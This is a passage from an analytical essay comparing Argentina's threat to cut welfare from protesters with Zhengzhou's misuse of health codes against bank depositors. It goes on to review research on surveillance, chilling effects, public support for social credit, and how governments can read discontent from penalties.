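Pickets continued. In April 2024 police cleared protesters from Avenida 9 de Julio in a clash that injured eight officers and two media workers, according to La Voz de San Justo's *Rige la norma que permite al Gobierno dejar sin planes sociales*. The Human Capital ministry has claimed that its measures reduced pickets nationwide. That may be right, but the protocol, the hotline and the removal of intermediaries all began in the same few days, so it is impossible to tell from a national decline what effect the threat to benefits had by itself.

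### Who lost payments, and what the courts did

The threat became a written rule, Resolution 84/2024, within hours of the April clash. It covered two programmes, Volver al Trabajo ("Back to Work") and Acompañamiento Social ("Social Support"), which together had more than 1.2 million recipients. Each recipient got 78,000 pesos a month, according to Hoy Día (2024). Anyone who obstructed transport or stopped others from moving freely on a public road would be removed from the programme immediately and have their payment suspended.

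There appears to be no official count of people who lost money this way. El Cronista wrote that the government suspended "thousands" in 2024 for joining pickets or demonstrations, but gave no source. La Voz de San Justo's *El gobierno anunció que dará de baja más de 27 mil planes* reported that the ministry cut 27,208 plans in early 2024. The ministry made those cuts because data checks had found irregularities, so they do not count as penalties for protest.

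On 28 February 2025 the federal judge Martín Cormick suspended the protest clauses. He saw signs that they were unlawful, since recipients might lose their income without a chance to defend themselves, and thought this could do irreparable harm to vulnerable people. The ministry replied that recipients could challenge a decision afterwards and that the judge had cited no actual case of arbitrary treatment, El Cronista reported. The lack of a cited case is a little surprising if officials had already removed thousands of people for picketing, though those removals may not have been arbitrary. The president's spokesman, Manuel Adorni, announced an appeal and said that the order helped "mafias" who made the poor march in exchange for a welfare plan, according to La Voz.

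While that dispute continued, the ministry widened the grounds for exclusion. Under Ministerio de Capital Humano's *Resolución 202/2025* (2025), people in custody awaiting a court's decision cannot receive either benefit until their release, and convicted people cannot until they have served their sentence. A protester whom a judge keeps in custody therefore loses the payment before trial. The preamble justifies the change by citing the conduct society expects of recipients and whether they deserve public help. This is close to the moral language of China's 2014 plan, although Argentina attached no points to it.

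A criminal court rejected a first challenge to the police protocol the day before the march, according to CIJur's *H.C. c/ Resolución 943/23 Ministerio de Seguridad* (2023). On 29 December 2025, Cormick annulled the protocol in a suit brought by CELS, a human rights organisation. Cormick held that the ministry had regulated constitutional rights under the guise of instructing the police, according to the 2026 appeal judgment of the Cámara Contencioso Administrativo Federal, the federal appeal court for administrative cases. Only Congress may regulate those rights, the judge held. The judge also criticised the ministry for ordering officers to collect data on protesters without mentioning the data protection law.

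The appeal court reversed this on 31 March 2026, which put the protocol back in force. El Cronista reported that the court treated the protocol as an administrative instruction about conduct that was already criminal, and left criminal judges to consider any police abuses case by case. CELS said it would go to the Supreme Court. In the more than two years before the ruling, the police had stopped applying the protocol for at most three months.

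The welfare penalty lost most of its importance for an unrelated reason. In July 2026 another appeal court allowed the government to stop paying Volver al Trabajo to about 900,000 people and offer them training vouchers instead, according to La Nación's *La Justicia le habilitó al Gobierno dejar de pagar el plan social*. The government presented this as a move from cash support to job training. Once the payments stop, it can no longer threaten to take them away from recipients who protest. Inflation had already reduced what a protester stood to lose, because the monthly payment was still 78,000 pesos, the same as in April 2024.

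### Amnesty's interviews

Amnesty published its study in August 2026. Its researchers interviewed 21 residents of Buenos Aires between October and December 2025, 13 individually and eight in groups. The interviewees included journalists, students, pensioners and human rights activists. The researchers also examined 11 public purchases of equipment and services, and sent four requests for information to the national and city governments.

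All 21 interviewees believed that the authorities were watching them or at least knew who they were, but they responded differently. Ana Tapia, whose pensioners' group marches to Congress every Wednesday, said the group had changed its strategies but continued its work. Paula Cejas, of the International Federation of Journalists, chose her words carefully online to avoid ending up "on a list". A media worker who now attended demonstrations only for work said that surveillance felt abstract compared with tear gas and assault. Another interviewee began skipping some marches after police kicked him.

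Two migrants had stopped protesting because they feared losing their immigration status. Their case is the closest match to a targeted penalty, since under the protocol police must pass on the details of temporary residents. They had far more to lose than 78,000 pesos a month, so the same chance of being identified meant a much larger expected loss.

The interviews provide little evidence about the welfare threat itself. They took place almost two years after it, the researchers did not choose interviewees based on whether they received benefits, and none of those quoted describes losing a payment. The researchers looked for people who had joined the marches near Congress, so they probably missed anyone whom the warnings had deterred from the start. Four of the interviewees volunteered in Amnesty's own youth group. The researchers did not compare the interviewees with similar people elsewhere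 or with themselves before 2023, and asking about the effects of surveillance may have led some interviewees to overstate them. Wider research on chilling effects can address some of these problems, but 21 interviews cannot show how many people stayed at home.

The purchasing records are firmer evidence, though only of what officials bought. The national security ministry spent at least $1.2 million, including $33,500 for a licence from Clearview AI, which matches faces against images collected from the internet. The city spent nearly $48 million, mostly on cameras and their connections. It also bought Clearview's software, but told Amnesty International in March 2026 that it was not using it because court orders still suspended facial recognition. Both governments also bought credit histories from a firm called Nosis, but the records don't indicate that either has used them against protesters.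 Amnesty, which campaigns for a ban on this kind of facial recognition, notes that its sample omits any purchases the state keeps secret.

### How Zhengzhou's health code worked

The Zhengzhou case began in April 2022, when four rural banks in Henan province stopped online withdrawals, supposedly for a system upgrade, and then refused to pay out cash at the counter. Police were investigating a shareholder. Customers from across China had savings in the banks, and in late May some protested outside the banking regulator in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital.

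Anyone travelling to such a protest needed a green health code. *When Grid Meets Web*, a paper on how the pandemic extended social control in Chinese neighbourhoods, describes how the code ran inside the phone apps WeChat and Alipay and was tied to the user's national identity number. It combined what users reported about themselves with transport records, phone locations, scans at building entrances, and data that local governments added. Green meant free movement, yellow a week of isolation, and red two weeks of quarantine. People with yellow or red codes also had to test negative several times before the colour could change.

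No law clearly obliged people to install the app, but they had to show it to use public transport or enter public places. Stations, shops and offices had thus already tied entry to the app, the kind of link a blacklist needs. Local governments also controlled the rules and could enter their own data. In Suzhou, for example, officials had engineers modify the system to track "key populations" around the city.

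### Red codes for 1,317 depositors

In mid-June, healthy depositors who had met no infected person found that their health codes had turned red. Some had just arrived by train. Their codes turned red when they scanned the code at an exit of Zhengzhou station, and they could not leave the building. City investigators later counted 1,317 affected depositors, 446 of them in Zhengzhou, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. The other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned the city's code from home, some while planning a trip.

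The restriction also spread beyond the people it was aimed at and beyond Zhengzhou. One woman in Zhengzhou told the magazine that the codes of four relatives under the same household registration had turned red with hers. A depositor in the coastal city of Qingdao saw her Zhengzhou code turn red, and a week later her Qingdao code did too, although she had not left the city.

The investigators found that two officials, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, had made the decision "without authorization" and ordered three other people to carry it out. Sixth Tone calls Feng a director in the city's epidemic prevention department. Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China’s Health Code System* (2022) calls him executive deputy secretary of the city's politics and law commission, the Party body that oversees the police and courts. He may well have held both posts. Another of the five ran the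 commission's "stability maintenance" department, which deals with unrest. Someone from the city's data operation also took part. Sixth Tone describes this person as a Big Data Bureau employee, and Caixin as a company executive.

Depositors exposed the scheme because they could tell their codes were wrong. A red code was supposed to mean infection or close contact, but these people were linked by their bank. Their accounts made national news, and the woman's code and those of her relatives turned green again the same day they had turned red. Online, critics called the app a "good citizen certificate", a phrase others had used for Suining's grades twelve years earlier. Even Hu Xijin, a prominent nationalist commentator, warned that misusing the codes could undermine the legitimacy of the Covid controls.

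On 22 June, Feng lost his Party post and his job, Zhang was demoted, and the other three received lesser discipline. The announcement did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer details. Chen Zhi, a Shanghai lawyer, pointed out that these were internal Party punishments and did not settle legal liability. The finding that Feng and Zhang acted without permission is also difficult to judge, because the body that reached it answers to the city Party leadership, which would otherwise have had to take the blame.

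### The codes turn red again

Two weeks later, more depositors reported red codes. Nine people from different provinces described them to Sixth Tone for *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), and one depositor said about 400 were planning to reach Zhengzhou that Friday, 8 July. The city's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during an upgrade the night before. A fault is possible, but it would be an unlikely coincidence if it mainly affected customers of the same few banks just before a planned protest.

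Red codes were suspiciously easy to remove. Jia Mei, a depositor and homemaker in Shandong province, found hers red at six in the morning and called Zhengzhou's city hotline two hours later. It turned green within minutes, without the tests that a real red code required. Another depositor, in Shenzhen, said that local authorities had taken him to a quarantine centre before he could resolve the problem. A commentary in the state newspaper People's Daily called for heavier punishment of whoever was responsible.

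Several thousand depositors still gathered in July outside the Zhengzhou branch of the central bank, according to *When Grid Meets Web*. Police and men in white shirts beat many of them, and dozens went to hospital. The red codes had kept some people away in June and perhaps in July, but they did not prevent a large protest, and the authorities resorted to violence.

Others suspected similar treatment. In the Los Angeles Times article *China’s COVID health apps being used for social and political control*, the human rights lawyer Wang Yu said her code turned yellow the day after she arrived in the city of Datong to advise people. After hours of argument and three negative tests, an official on the phone offered to change it to green, and it changed ten minutes later. The call confirms that staff could change a code by hand, but not why hers turned yellow, since the system also restricted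 a great many people who were not politically active. The government announced the end of the national app in December 2022, soon after protests against the Covid restrictions, though cities and provinces kept their own versions for a time.

### A threat in one city, a barrier in the other

Argentina's government needed publicity, so it used television and station loudspeakers, whereas the Zhengzhou officials needed secrecy, because a red code worked only as long as guards and station staff thought it was a health matter. Unlike a recipient at Constitución, a depositor stuck inside the station was not deciding whether a protest was worth the penalty, so the first red codes were more a barrier than a deterrent. Once the news was out they became a deterrent as well, since anyone thinking of going to Zhengzhou in July could expect to lose the use of trains and shops for a while. Several thousand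 people evidently thought the protest was worth it.

Officials needed different information depending on whether they acted before or after a protest. To punish someone for blocking a road, the state has to pick that person out of a crowd, match the face to a name and find the name on a welfare list. To prevent a protest, Zhengzhou's officials needed only a list of people with a reason to attend, which the banks' records provided. Identifying people this way took almost no effort, but it meant restricting them for having a savings account, and some of the 1,317 may never have planned to protest.

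The penalties also differed in what people stood to lose. Argentina threatened to cut off an income indefinitely, but only for people who received the benefit, so pensioners and salaried workers could march without that risk. In China, nearly everyone needed a green code in 2022. A red code cost people less money and usually lasted a few days at most, but it took effect immediately and could lead to quarantine.

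Secrecy protected officials less than a published rule did. Opponents of Argentina's rule could read it and challenge it, and the courts spent more than two years deciding what the government was allowed to do. In Zhengzhou there was no rule to challenge, but the scheme collapsed within days of becoming news and five people were punished for it. That quick correction depended on press coverage that Chinese censors happened to allow, and on victims most readers could sympathise with, since savers who have lost their money attract more support in China than human rights lawyers do.

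People made the important decisions in both places. A minister chose to threaten welfare payments, and two city officials chose which codes to change. Cameras, databases and apps made these decisions easier to carry out, but no program judged anyone to be a troublemaker.

Both governments threatened to cut off a payment or a pass that people could not do without. This was quicker than the kind of social scoring people usually fear, in which software watches everyone and adjusts a lifelong score. Neither government kept a running score. Nobody in Buenos Aires lost points for attending repeated marches, and the depositors' earlier conduct did not affect the colour of their health codes. A ban on scoring might therefore not cover this method. A right to a hearing before losing a benefit, or a rule against using health data for policing, would at least make it harder to use.

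A running score could still be worse in one respect, because its penalties might be harder to expose. Someone in Zhengzhou had to select the depositors, so investigators could name the people responsible, and the victims noticed the red codes because they were so plainly out of place. If a published formula restricted travel after every unauthorised protest, a refused ticket would look routine, and a newspaper might find no individual decision to report.

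## Do people dissent less when they are watched and scored?

People become slightly less willing to express political views when reminded of surveillance, and police use of facial recognition appears to have reduced protest in China. The effect of a social score is much less certain because almost no study has tested one. Researchers have instead examined surveillance notices, new camera systems and the exposure of secret monitoring, which mainly change p, people's chance of being identified, or their estimate of it. A score mainly changes L, the loss if they are identified. Genevsky's experiment used social credit scores, but it measured trust and cooperation, not dissent.

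A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or action because they fear surveillance or punishment. It is hard to measure because researchers have to estimate what people would otherwise have said or done. Interviews such as Amnesty's in Buenos Aires cannot provide that estimate, but researchers can get one from an experiment in which they remind a random group of participants about surveillance and compare them with the rest.

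### Experiments with surveillance reminders

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in Kazakhstan in November 2023 with 5,025 participants. The government there has repeatedly monitored internet traffic through service providers. In January 2022, mass protests ended with hundreds of deaths and thousands of arrests. One group read that the government might be able to see what they did online, a second read that encryption would keep their answers confidential, and a control group read neither message. Everyone then answered questions on sensitive and harmless topics.

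The reminder reduced the response rate to sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The drop was 4.2 points for questions about domestic politics and between 2.5 and 3.1 points for questions about international issues. The promise of confidentiality made no detectable difference, perhaps because people did not believe it.

People who followed foreign media reacted more strongly (6.1 points) than those who did not (0.9 points). Karpa suggests that those who follow foreign media know better which topics are dangerous. They are also more willing than others to express political opinions, so even if the average effect is small, it may be larger among the people most likely to speak up. But media habits were not randomly assigned, so something else about these people could explain the difference.

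The control group also lived in Kazakhstan and knew what its government could do, so the experiment measures the effect of one more reminder. That effect is probably smaller than the effect of the whole surveillance system. Skipping a survey question is a much smaller sacrifice than staying away from a march, and nobody threatened the participants with a penalty.

A similar experiment in the United States, published by Elizabeth Stoycheff in 2016, found that people who knew about government monitoring and accepted it as necessary were less willing to voice opinions they thought were unpopular. These people may not have feared the police.

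*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu 2023) compared surveillance by cameras and software with surveillance by human informers, giving college students in two regions of China different information about how surveillance worked. Both kinds deterred political participation, but the digital kind did less damage to trust between people. Xu argues that people find digital surveillance less offensive because no human intrudes on their private lives. If so, a government could use it to deter the same amount of dissent with less resentment, although students' survey answers are only a rough guide to what they would do.

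### Surveillance and protest in Chinese cities

Police tend to buy cameras where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if cameras cause protests. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using weather that makes protests more likely, since police can't control it. They compared how much unrest this weather produced in places where police had bought a lot of facial-recognition technology and in places where they had bought little.

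The same weather led to less unrest where the police had bought more surveillance AI. Purchases by other government agencies had no such effect, so the result is less likely to reflect only how rich or technically advanced a place was. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*. This is the best evidence that surveillance reduces actual protest, but Beraja and colleagues caution that AI is not yet the main source of China's political stability.

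Protests may become less frequent because police stop people on the way, not only because more people decide to stay at home. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, describes how this works under the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that China began planning in 1998. When a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. This stops people who were willing to protest despite the consequences.

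Xu compared counties that the project reached at different times. Counties that had completed its first phase spent about 4 to 12% more on public security than they otherwise would have. When a later phase added street cameras, counties in the pilot scheme arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year, compared with an average of 0.13. These figures measure what governments did, not how much people dissented. The gap in arrests had closed by 2017, and Xu could not tell whether the police had already arrested most dissidents or dissidents had learned to hide.

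The same counties also spent less on welfare and other public goods. Xu argues that a government that cannot identify its most determined opponents has to keep everyone else content so that few people join them. Once it can identify them, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. People who never dissent may therefore lose from surveillance too.

Human workers still do much of the watching. The sociologist Han Zhang and colleagues analysed 51,611 government contracts to identify which Chinese cities digitally monitored their "grid workers", who watch households and settle local disputes. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) explains that these workers carry phones that track their movements, and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Protests fell by a statistically significant amount in cities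 that introduced such monitoring. A points scheme that relies on local officials to report bad conduct would face the same problem of officials neglecting their work.

Surveillance may also deter people less over time. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two Chinese pilot projects that happened to coincide with two national surveys. New surveillance made people significantly more obedient in everyday life, but the effect faded, and adding more surveillance did not restore it. Chen and Zhan think people got used to the cameras and revised their estimates of the risk. In terms of the price of dissent, people may have overestimated p at first and then learned from experience. However, everyday obedience is broader than political compliance, and getting used to cameras would not help a petitioner whom the police stop at the station.

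### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

The best-known study of chilling effects has a weaker design, but it records what people did rather than what they told a pollster. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the agency's mass surveillance of online communications. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether people then became less willing to read about terrorism on Wikipedia.

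The legal scholar Jon Penney chose 48 English-language Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords used by the US Department of Homeland Security, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Together they received more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Their average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million before Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures about US government surveillance to 2.25 million afterwards.

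That comparison doesn't account for any trend already under way, so Penney fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after June 2013. The article on Hamas distorted the results, because wars in Gaza pushed its views as high as 1.2 million in a month. Views of the other 47 articles fell immediately by about 24%. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month, then began to fall by about 26,000 a month.

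Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% that June, which leaves about nine percentage points to explain. Penney compared the 30 articles most likely to raise privacy concerns with articles on less sensitive subjects. The 30 articles immediately lost about 26% of their views, while articles on infrastructure lost only 2%. Articles on domestic security agencies lost 19% in one analysis and 7% in another that corrected for correlation between successive months. Neither fall was statistically significant, but the difference between them shows how much the estimated size of the chilling effect depends on the method.

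The evidence for a lasting effect is also fragile. If the Hamas article stays in the data, the trend after June 2013 does not change significantly. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look larger. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid these topics if they knew the government was watching. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale of 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint. Reading an encyclopedia is not dissent, although someone who avoids reading about a controversial subject is probably less likely to speak about it.

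### Conformity and the pace of social change

Nobody was known to have gone to prison for reading Wikipedia, so Penney doubts that fear of prosecution fully explains the fall in views. Frederick Schauer's 1978 legal theory attributed chilling effects to fear of legal penalties and uncertainty about what the law forbids. Daniel Solove later argued that surveillance also makes people fear being exposed or seen as deviant. In his more recent book, also called *Chilling Effects*, Penney emphasises conformity, in which people who feel watched adjust their behaviour to what they think others expect, even if no rule requires it.

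This account differs from a price of dissent, which requires people to have some idea of the penalty. Someone who conforms may stay silent without knowing of any penalty, and vague rules may make the silence worse. The Wikipedia data fit this account, but they also fit a price of dissent if people imagine a tiny chance of a very large loss.

In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (July 2026), Penney and the security technologist Bruce Schneier apply the idea to automated law enforcement. They predict that AI systems will soon notice offences such as littering or jaywalking, add them to a person's official record and issue a fine immediately. They argue that surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority strengthen chilling effects, and that AI would combine all four, making people more conformist and dissent increasingly rare.

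Penney and Schneier also argue that systems that watch and score people would hold back social progress. Same-sex relationships and recreational cannabis use were once illegal and widely considered immoral. Over several decades, many people came to see them as morally acceptable before the law changed. Penney and Schneier say this required a counterculture that could break the old rules and show others that the results were acceptable, which perfect enforcement would have largely prevented.

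The arithmetic supports part of their argument. Suppose someone smokes cannabis once a week and the fine is 100. If the police catch one use in a hundred, the expected fines are about 52 a year. If software catches every use, they are 5,200. Few people would keep smoking, and those who did would be unusually rich or stubborn, which would make them less persuasive examples to everyone else.

But strict enforcement can turn people against a law. Voters can ignore a law that the police rarely enforce, whereas millions of cannabis users who were fined every week would have a strong reason to demand its repeal. Such a backlash would help a small, unpopular minority much less, because most voters would never be fined. People can also learn from places where the conduct is already legal. Penney and Schneier therefore overstate the case when they call progress "impossible" under such surveillance,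 though it could well become slower, especially for minorities. They acknowledge that the technology has no real historical precedent, so their argument is a forecast.

### Why people still protest in China

In November 2022 thousands of people in China protested in the streets to demand an end to strict Covid controls. *Building a Panopticon Through Nodal Governance* (Chen, 2024) describes these protests as the country's largest since 1989. They took place under a health code system that had monitored more than 900 million people at its peak. On 7 December the Communist Party announced the end of its "zero-Covid" policy.

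In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) cite the China Dissent Monitor, which records protests, as evidence that public dissent in China has continued to rise even as digital control has increased. They argue that surveillance makes organising harder but does nothing about unpaid wages, seized land or polluted water.

A rising number of protests is compatible with the finding that facial recognition reduces them. Grievances may have grown enough to outweigh the effect of surveillance, and Carrozza and colleagues accept that there might have been even more protests without it. The price of dissent is also less likely to deter people with a lot to gain. A worker who is owed 5,000 in wages, and thinks a protest has a one-in-five chance of recovering them, expects to gain 1,000. A price of 600 will not deter that worker,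 but it will deter someone for whom expressing an opinion is worth 300. Surveillance could therefore suppress general criticism while many protests over wages continue. The protests of November 2022 do not fit this pattern neatly, because some participants directly criticised the country's leaders and political system.

Repression can also provoke the dissent it is meant to prevent. Chen cites research that Chinese internet users are more likely to defy censorship after it has affected them or their friends. Carrozza and colleagues write that people may lose trust in institutions that watch and censor them, and that lower trust tends to go with more protest.

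Whether repression reduces dissent seems to depend on when it happens. In a study of Guatemala that Xu discusses, police repression could destroy opposition groups while they were still organising in secret, but repression of open protests led to more dissent. This suggests that governments gain more from quietly stopping a few organisers than from publicly punishing a crowd. A government does the opposite if it uses a social score to penalise everyone who has already joined a protest.

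### When a fine makes things worse

A penalty can also encourage the conduct it punishes, as Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with the children when parents collected them late. For four weeks the researchers counted late parents. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who arrived more than ten minutes late, a small sum compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels. The other four centres changed nothing.

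After the fine began, the number of parents who came late rose over several weeks and settled at about twice its original level. It did not rise in the four centres without a fine. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but lateness stayed high until the study ended in week 20.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may at first have seen the teacher's patience as a favour they should not abuse, and later as a service they could buy. In Cooter's terms, they would have been treating an intended sanction as a price. Parents may also have learned from the fine that the worst consequence of often being late was a charge of 10 shekels, when before they did not know what the centre might do.

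The first explanation applies to dissent only in special cases. A fine can replace guilt only if people would otherwise feel guilty, and committed dissenters usually think they are doing the right thing. The explanation might apply to people who stay away from an illegal march out of respect for the law, or who feel bad about blocking their neighbours' road. A small fixed charge could make them feel they had paid for the inconvenience.

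The second explanation applies more easily to social scoring. In a country where critics fear an unpredictable visit from the police, a published deduction of 10 points per petition could make petitioning seem safer. The case of the Chinese man who lost 950 points for repeated petitions does not show that the deduction encouraged him, and no experiment has tested whether such a rule increases dissent. The rule would be most likely to increase dissent if people believed the deduction replaced harsher punishments. If the police could still detain petitioners, losing points would only add to the punishment.

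A large penalty is also unlikely to work like the day-care fine. Few parents would have come late if lateness had meant losing their child's place. Bundling also makes people less likely to treat the penalty as a licence to dissent, because a low score suggests to strangers that the person is dishonest. Someone who pays 10 shekels can feel that the matter is settled, but a bad reputation continues to harm the person who has it.

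### Public support for social credit

Approval of social credit in China is high, but it varies between groups. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) found the strongest support among older people and wealthier, better-educated and urban residents. These groups tended to see social credit as a source of benefits and a way to make people deal honestly with each other, even though they might seem the most likely to worry about privacy.

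Support for social credit depends partly on what people know about it. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, ran an experiment with 750 students at three Chinese universities. Some read about the system punishing a drunk driver who caused an accident, some about it punishing a citizen who criticised the government, some about both, and a control group about neither. SCCEI reports that average support was 7.5 out of 10, and that reading about the punished critic lowered it by 12%, or about 0.9 points. The drunk-driving example did not raise support.

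The effect was larger among students who got their information only from state media, perhaps because the repressive use surprised them more. Only 2.8% of the 646 state media reports on social credit that the researchers examined were negative. A single sentence in one report mentioned possible political repression. Yet at least ten local governments had written penalties for petitioners or protesters into their schemes, according to SCCEI.

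Of these studies, the experiment comes closest to testing political scoring, but it measured approval of the system rather than willingness to dissent. Even after the bad news, average support would have been about 6.6 out of 10. The participants were elite students, and some may have hidden their real opinions (preference falsification).

Later work is consistent with this. Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, tested Western and Chinese descriptions of social credit on 1,600 people in China. The Western description reduced support only when it mentioned monitoring of social behaviour, not of financial behaviour alone. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which combines a survey experiment with 50 interviews in China, reports that learning about digital control slightly increased people's negative emotions and greatly reduced their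 positive ones.

Much less is known about attitudes elsewhere. In *State surveillance in the digital age*, Turha, Vrhovec and Bernik (2024) surveyed 147 Slovenian users of Facebook and Instagram about a similar register. People who thought the register would be useful were more favourable towards it. The sample consisted of volunteers recruited through social media, so the results may not represent Slovenians in general.

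A national survey of 2,028 Chinese internet users offers some support for Tirole's idea that citizens would punish each other. In it, 62% said they would see a friend with a low score differently or hesitate to think well of them, SCCEI reports. If people behaved as they said they would, a low score would damage even the close friendships that survive in Tirole's model. But the question was hypothetical, and respondents may have imagined a friend who cheated customers rather than one who signed a petition.

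These findings point to a problem for any government that wants a score to be both popular and politically effective. The score needs publicity to deter criticism, but that publicity also makes people like the system less.

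## Can a government read discontent from its own scores?

A government can learn something about discontent from its own scores, but much less than traders learn from a market price. A count of dissenters leaves out everyone who is unhappy but deterred by the current penalty, and those people matter most if the penalty ever stops working. China's censors have partly got around this problem by leaving much criticism online, though mostly criticism that the central government can tolerate.

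### What a market price communicates

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central planner could gather all the knowledge an economy depends on, because each person has only a small part of it. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows of short-lived opportunities. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge to a central office, because compiling them means ignoring differences of place and quality that may determine what someone should do.

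Prices let people act on such knowledge without collecting it. If a source of tin disappears or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises, and its users economise or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them need to know why. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network that passes on only the most essential information.

The price of tin reflects what buyers and sellers know because their trades move it, but officials set the penalty for a petition, so its size reflects only what the officials think. They can learn about citizens only from how many petition anyway, much as a monopolist sets a price and counts the sales. Hayek added that prices convey less information as they become more rigid, and a deduction in a published rulebook may not change for years.

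Tin buyers can also respond anonymously, and Hayek marvelled that a shortage could guide tens of thousands of people whom months of investigation could not identify. The price of dissent works only if the authorities can identify people, which gives people a reason to hide. A tin buyer can ignore the cause of a shortage, but a government that wants to calm a protest has to know whether the crowd wants its unpaid wages or a new government. A count of "unauthorised petitions" does not distinguish between these demands.

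The analogy works better for citizens, who can act on a published deduction without knowing why officials chose it. Accepting a deduction in order to march is also more convincing evidence of discontent than a survey answer, because someone who gives up a month's benefit to protest is probably sincere.

### Two towns with the same number of dissenters

Let B be what a person gains from one act of dissent, measured in the same units as the price P. It includes the satisfaction of speaking out and any hope of success. The person dissents if B is greater than P, so the authority sees only the share of people whose B is greater than the current price.

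In town A, people's benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In town B, 80% of people have a benefit of 0 and 20% have a benefit of 100.

| Price of dissent | Share dissenting in town A | Share dissenting in town B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 20% |
| 70 | 30% | 20% |
| 40 | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 20% |

When the price of dissent is 80, the two towns look the same. But most people in town A would protest if that price were low enough, whereas town B has a determined minority and everyone else there has no wish to protest. If a rise in food prices adds 30 to everyone's benefit from protesting and the price of dissent stays at 80, half of town A will protest, while the share in town B will still be 20%.

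Real counts are harder to interpret because people in the same town risk different losses when they dissent. A salaried worker at a march in Buenos Aires risked less than a welfare recipient did. Under a bundled score like the one in Tirole's model, the loss also depends on how considerate a person is. A low turnout could therefore mean that few people are angry, or that the angry ones have the most to lose.

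### Learning by changing the penalty

The authority could tell the towns apart by trying different penalties. It might pick some districts at random, cut the penalty there from 80 to 70, and compare them with the rest. Districts like town A would show a rise from 20% to 30%, and districts like town B would show no change. It would need many districts, because neighbours influence each other and a whole town may count as little more than one observation. Changing the penalty everywhere and comparing the months before and after would be simpler, but changes in wages, prices or news could also explain any difference.

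Raising the penalty looks safer, but officials would learn only how strongly the existing dissenters feel. At a penalty of 90, dissent would fall to 10% in town A and stay at 20% in town B. Imagine a town C, where 20% of people have a benefit of 100 and everyone else has a benefit of 70. At a penalty of 80 or 90, officials could not distinguish it from town B. Even a cautious cut to 75 would change nothing, so they might conclude that they could safely go further, but at 69 the whole town would protest.

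If a government cuts the penalty for dissent to 10 and discovers that it has a town like town A, 90% of the residents are already on the streets. They have also learned how widespread the discontent is, and restoring the penalty will not make them forget it.

Citizens may also distrust a temporary reduction in the penalty. The system records anyone who marches while the penalty is low, and officials can raise it afterwards. In the Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, Mao Zedong invited criticism of the Communist Party. The Party then branded hundreds of thousands of people "rightists", many of them for what they had said. People who remember such episodes may stay at home even when the announced penalty is low, in which case the experiment will understate discontent.

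### Why a quiet town can suddenly erupt

Preference falsification can make a government look much safer than it is. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that people who dislike their government hide their dislike as long as the opposition seems weak. A minor event can then make the opposition look slightly larger, which encourages others to join, and a government that seemed secure may collapse. The article appeared in the year communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, to the surprise of their leaders and opponents.

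The two towns show how this can happen. Suppose the police can identify and penalise at most 20% of residents, and each penalty is 80. If a rumour brings out 22% one day, each protester's chance of a penalty drops to 20 in 22, and the expected penalty falls to about 73. In town A, 27% of people now find it worth protesting. Once they join, the expected penalty falls to about 59, which is low enough for 41%. The protest keeps growing until it includes 80% of the town, at which point the expected penalty is only 20. In town B the same surge dies out, because the extra people have nothing to gain.

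Automatic identification would weaken this mechanism. If cameras could identify every marcher and software could penalise them all, the price would stay at 80 no matter how large the crowd grew. A big crowd can still raise B, because it has a better chance of success and makes each protester feel less alone.

Kuran's theory is hard to test in advance because it attributes surprises to opinions that nobody could observe. But it explains why rulers would want to know about discontent while hiding from citizens how widespread it is.

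### The dictator's dilemma

On 21 August 1968, tens of thousands of Romanians cheered Nicolae Ceaușescu in a Bucharest square as he condemned the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. In December 1989, another crowd jeered him as he spoke from a balcony on the same square. He was visibly shocked, and within four days he and his wife were dead. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses his case to introduce Ronald Wintrobe's 1998 argument that the more people fear a ruler, the less they say what they think, so the ruler knows less and has more reason to feel insecure.

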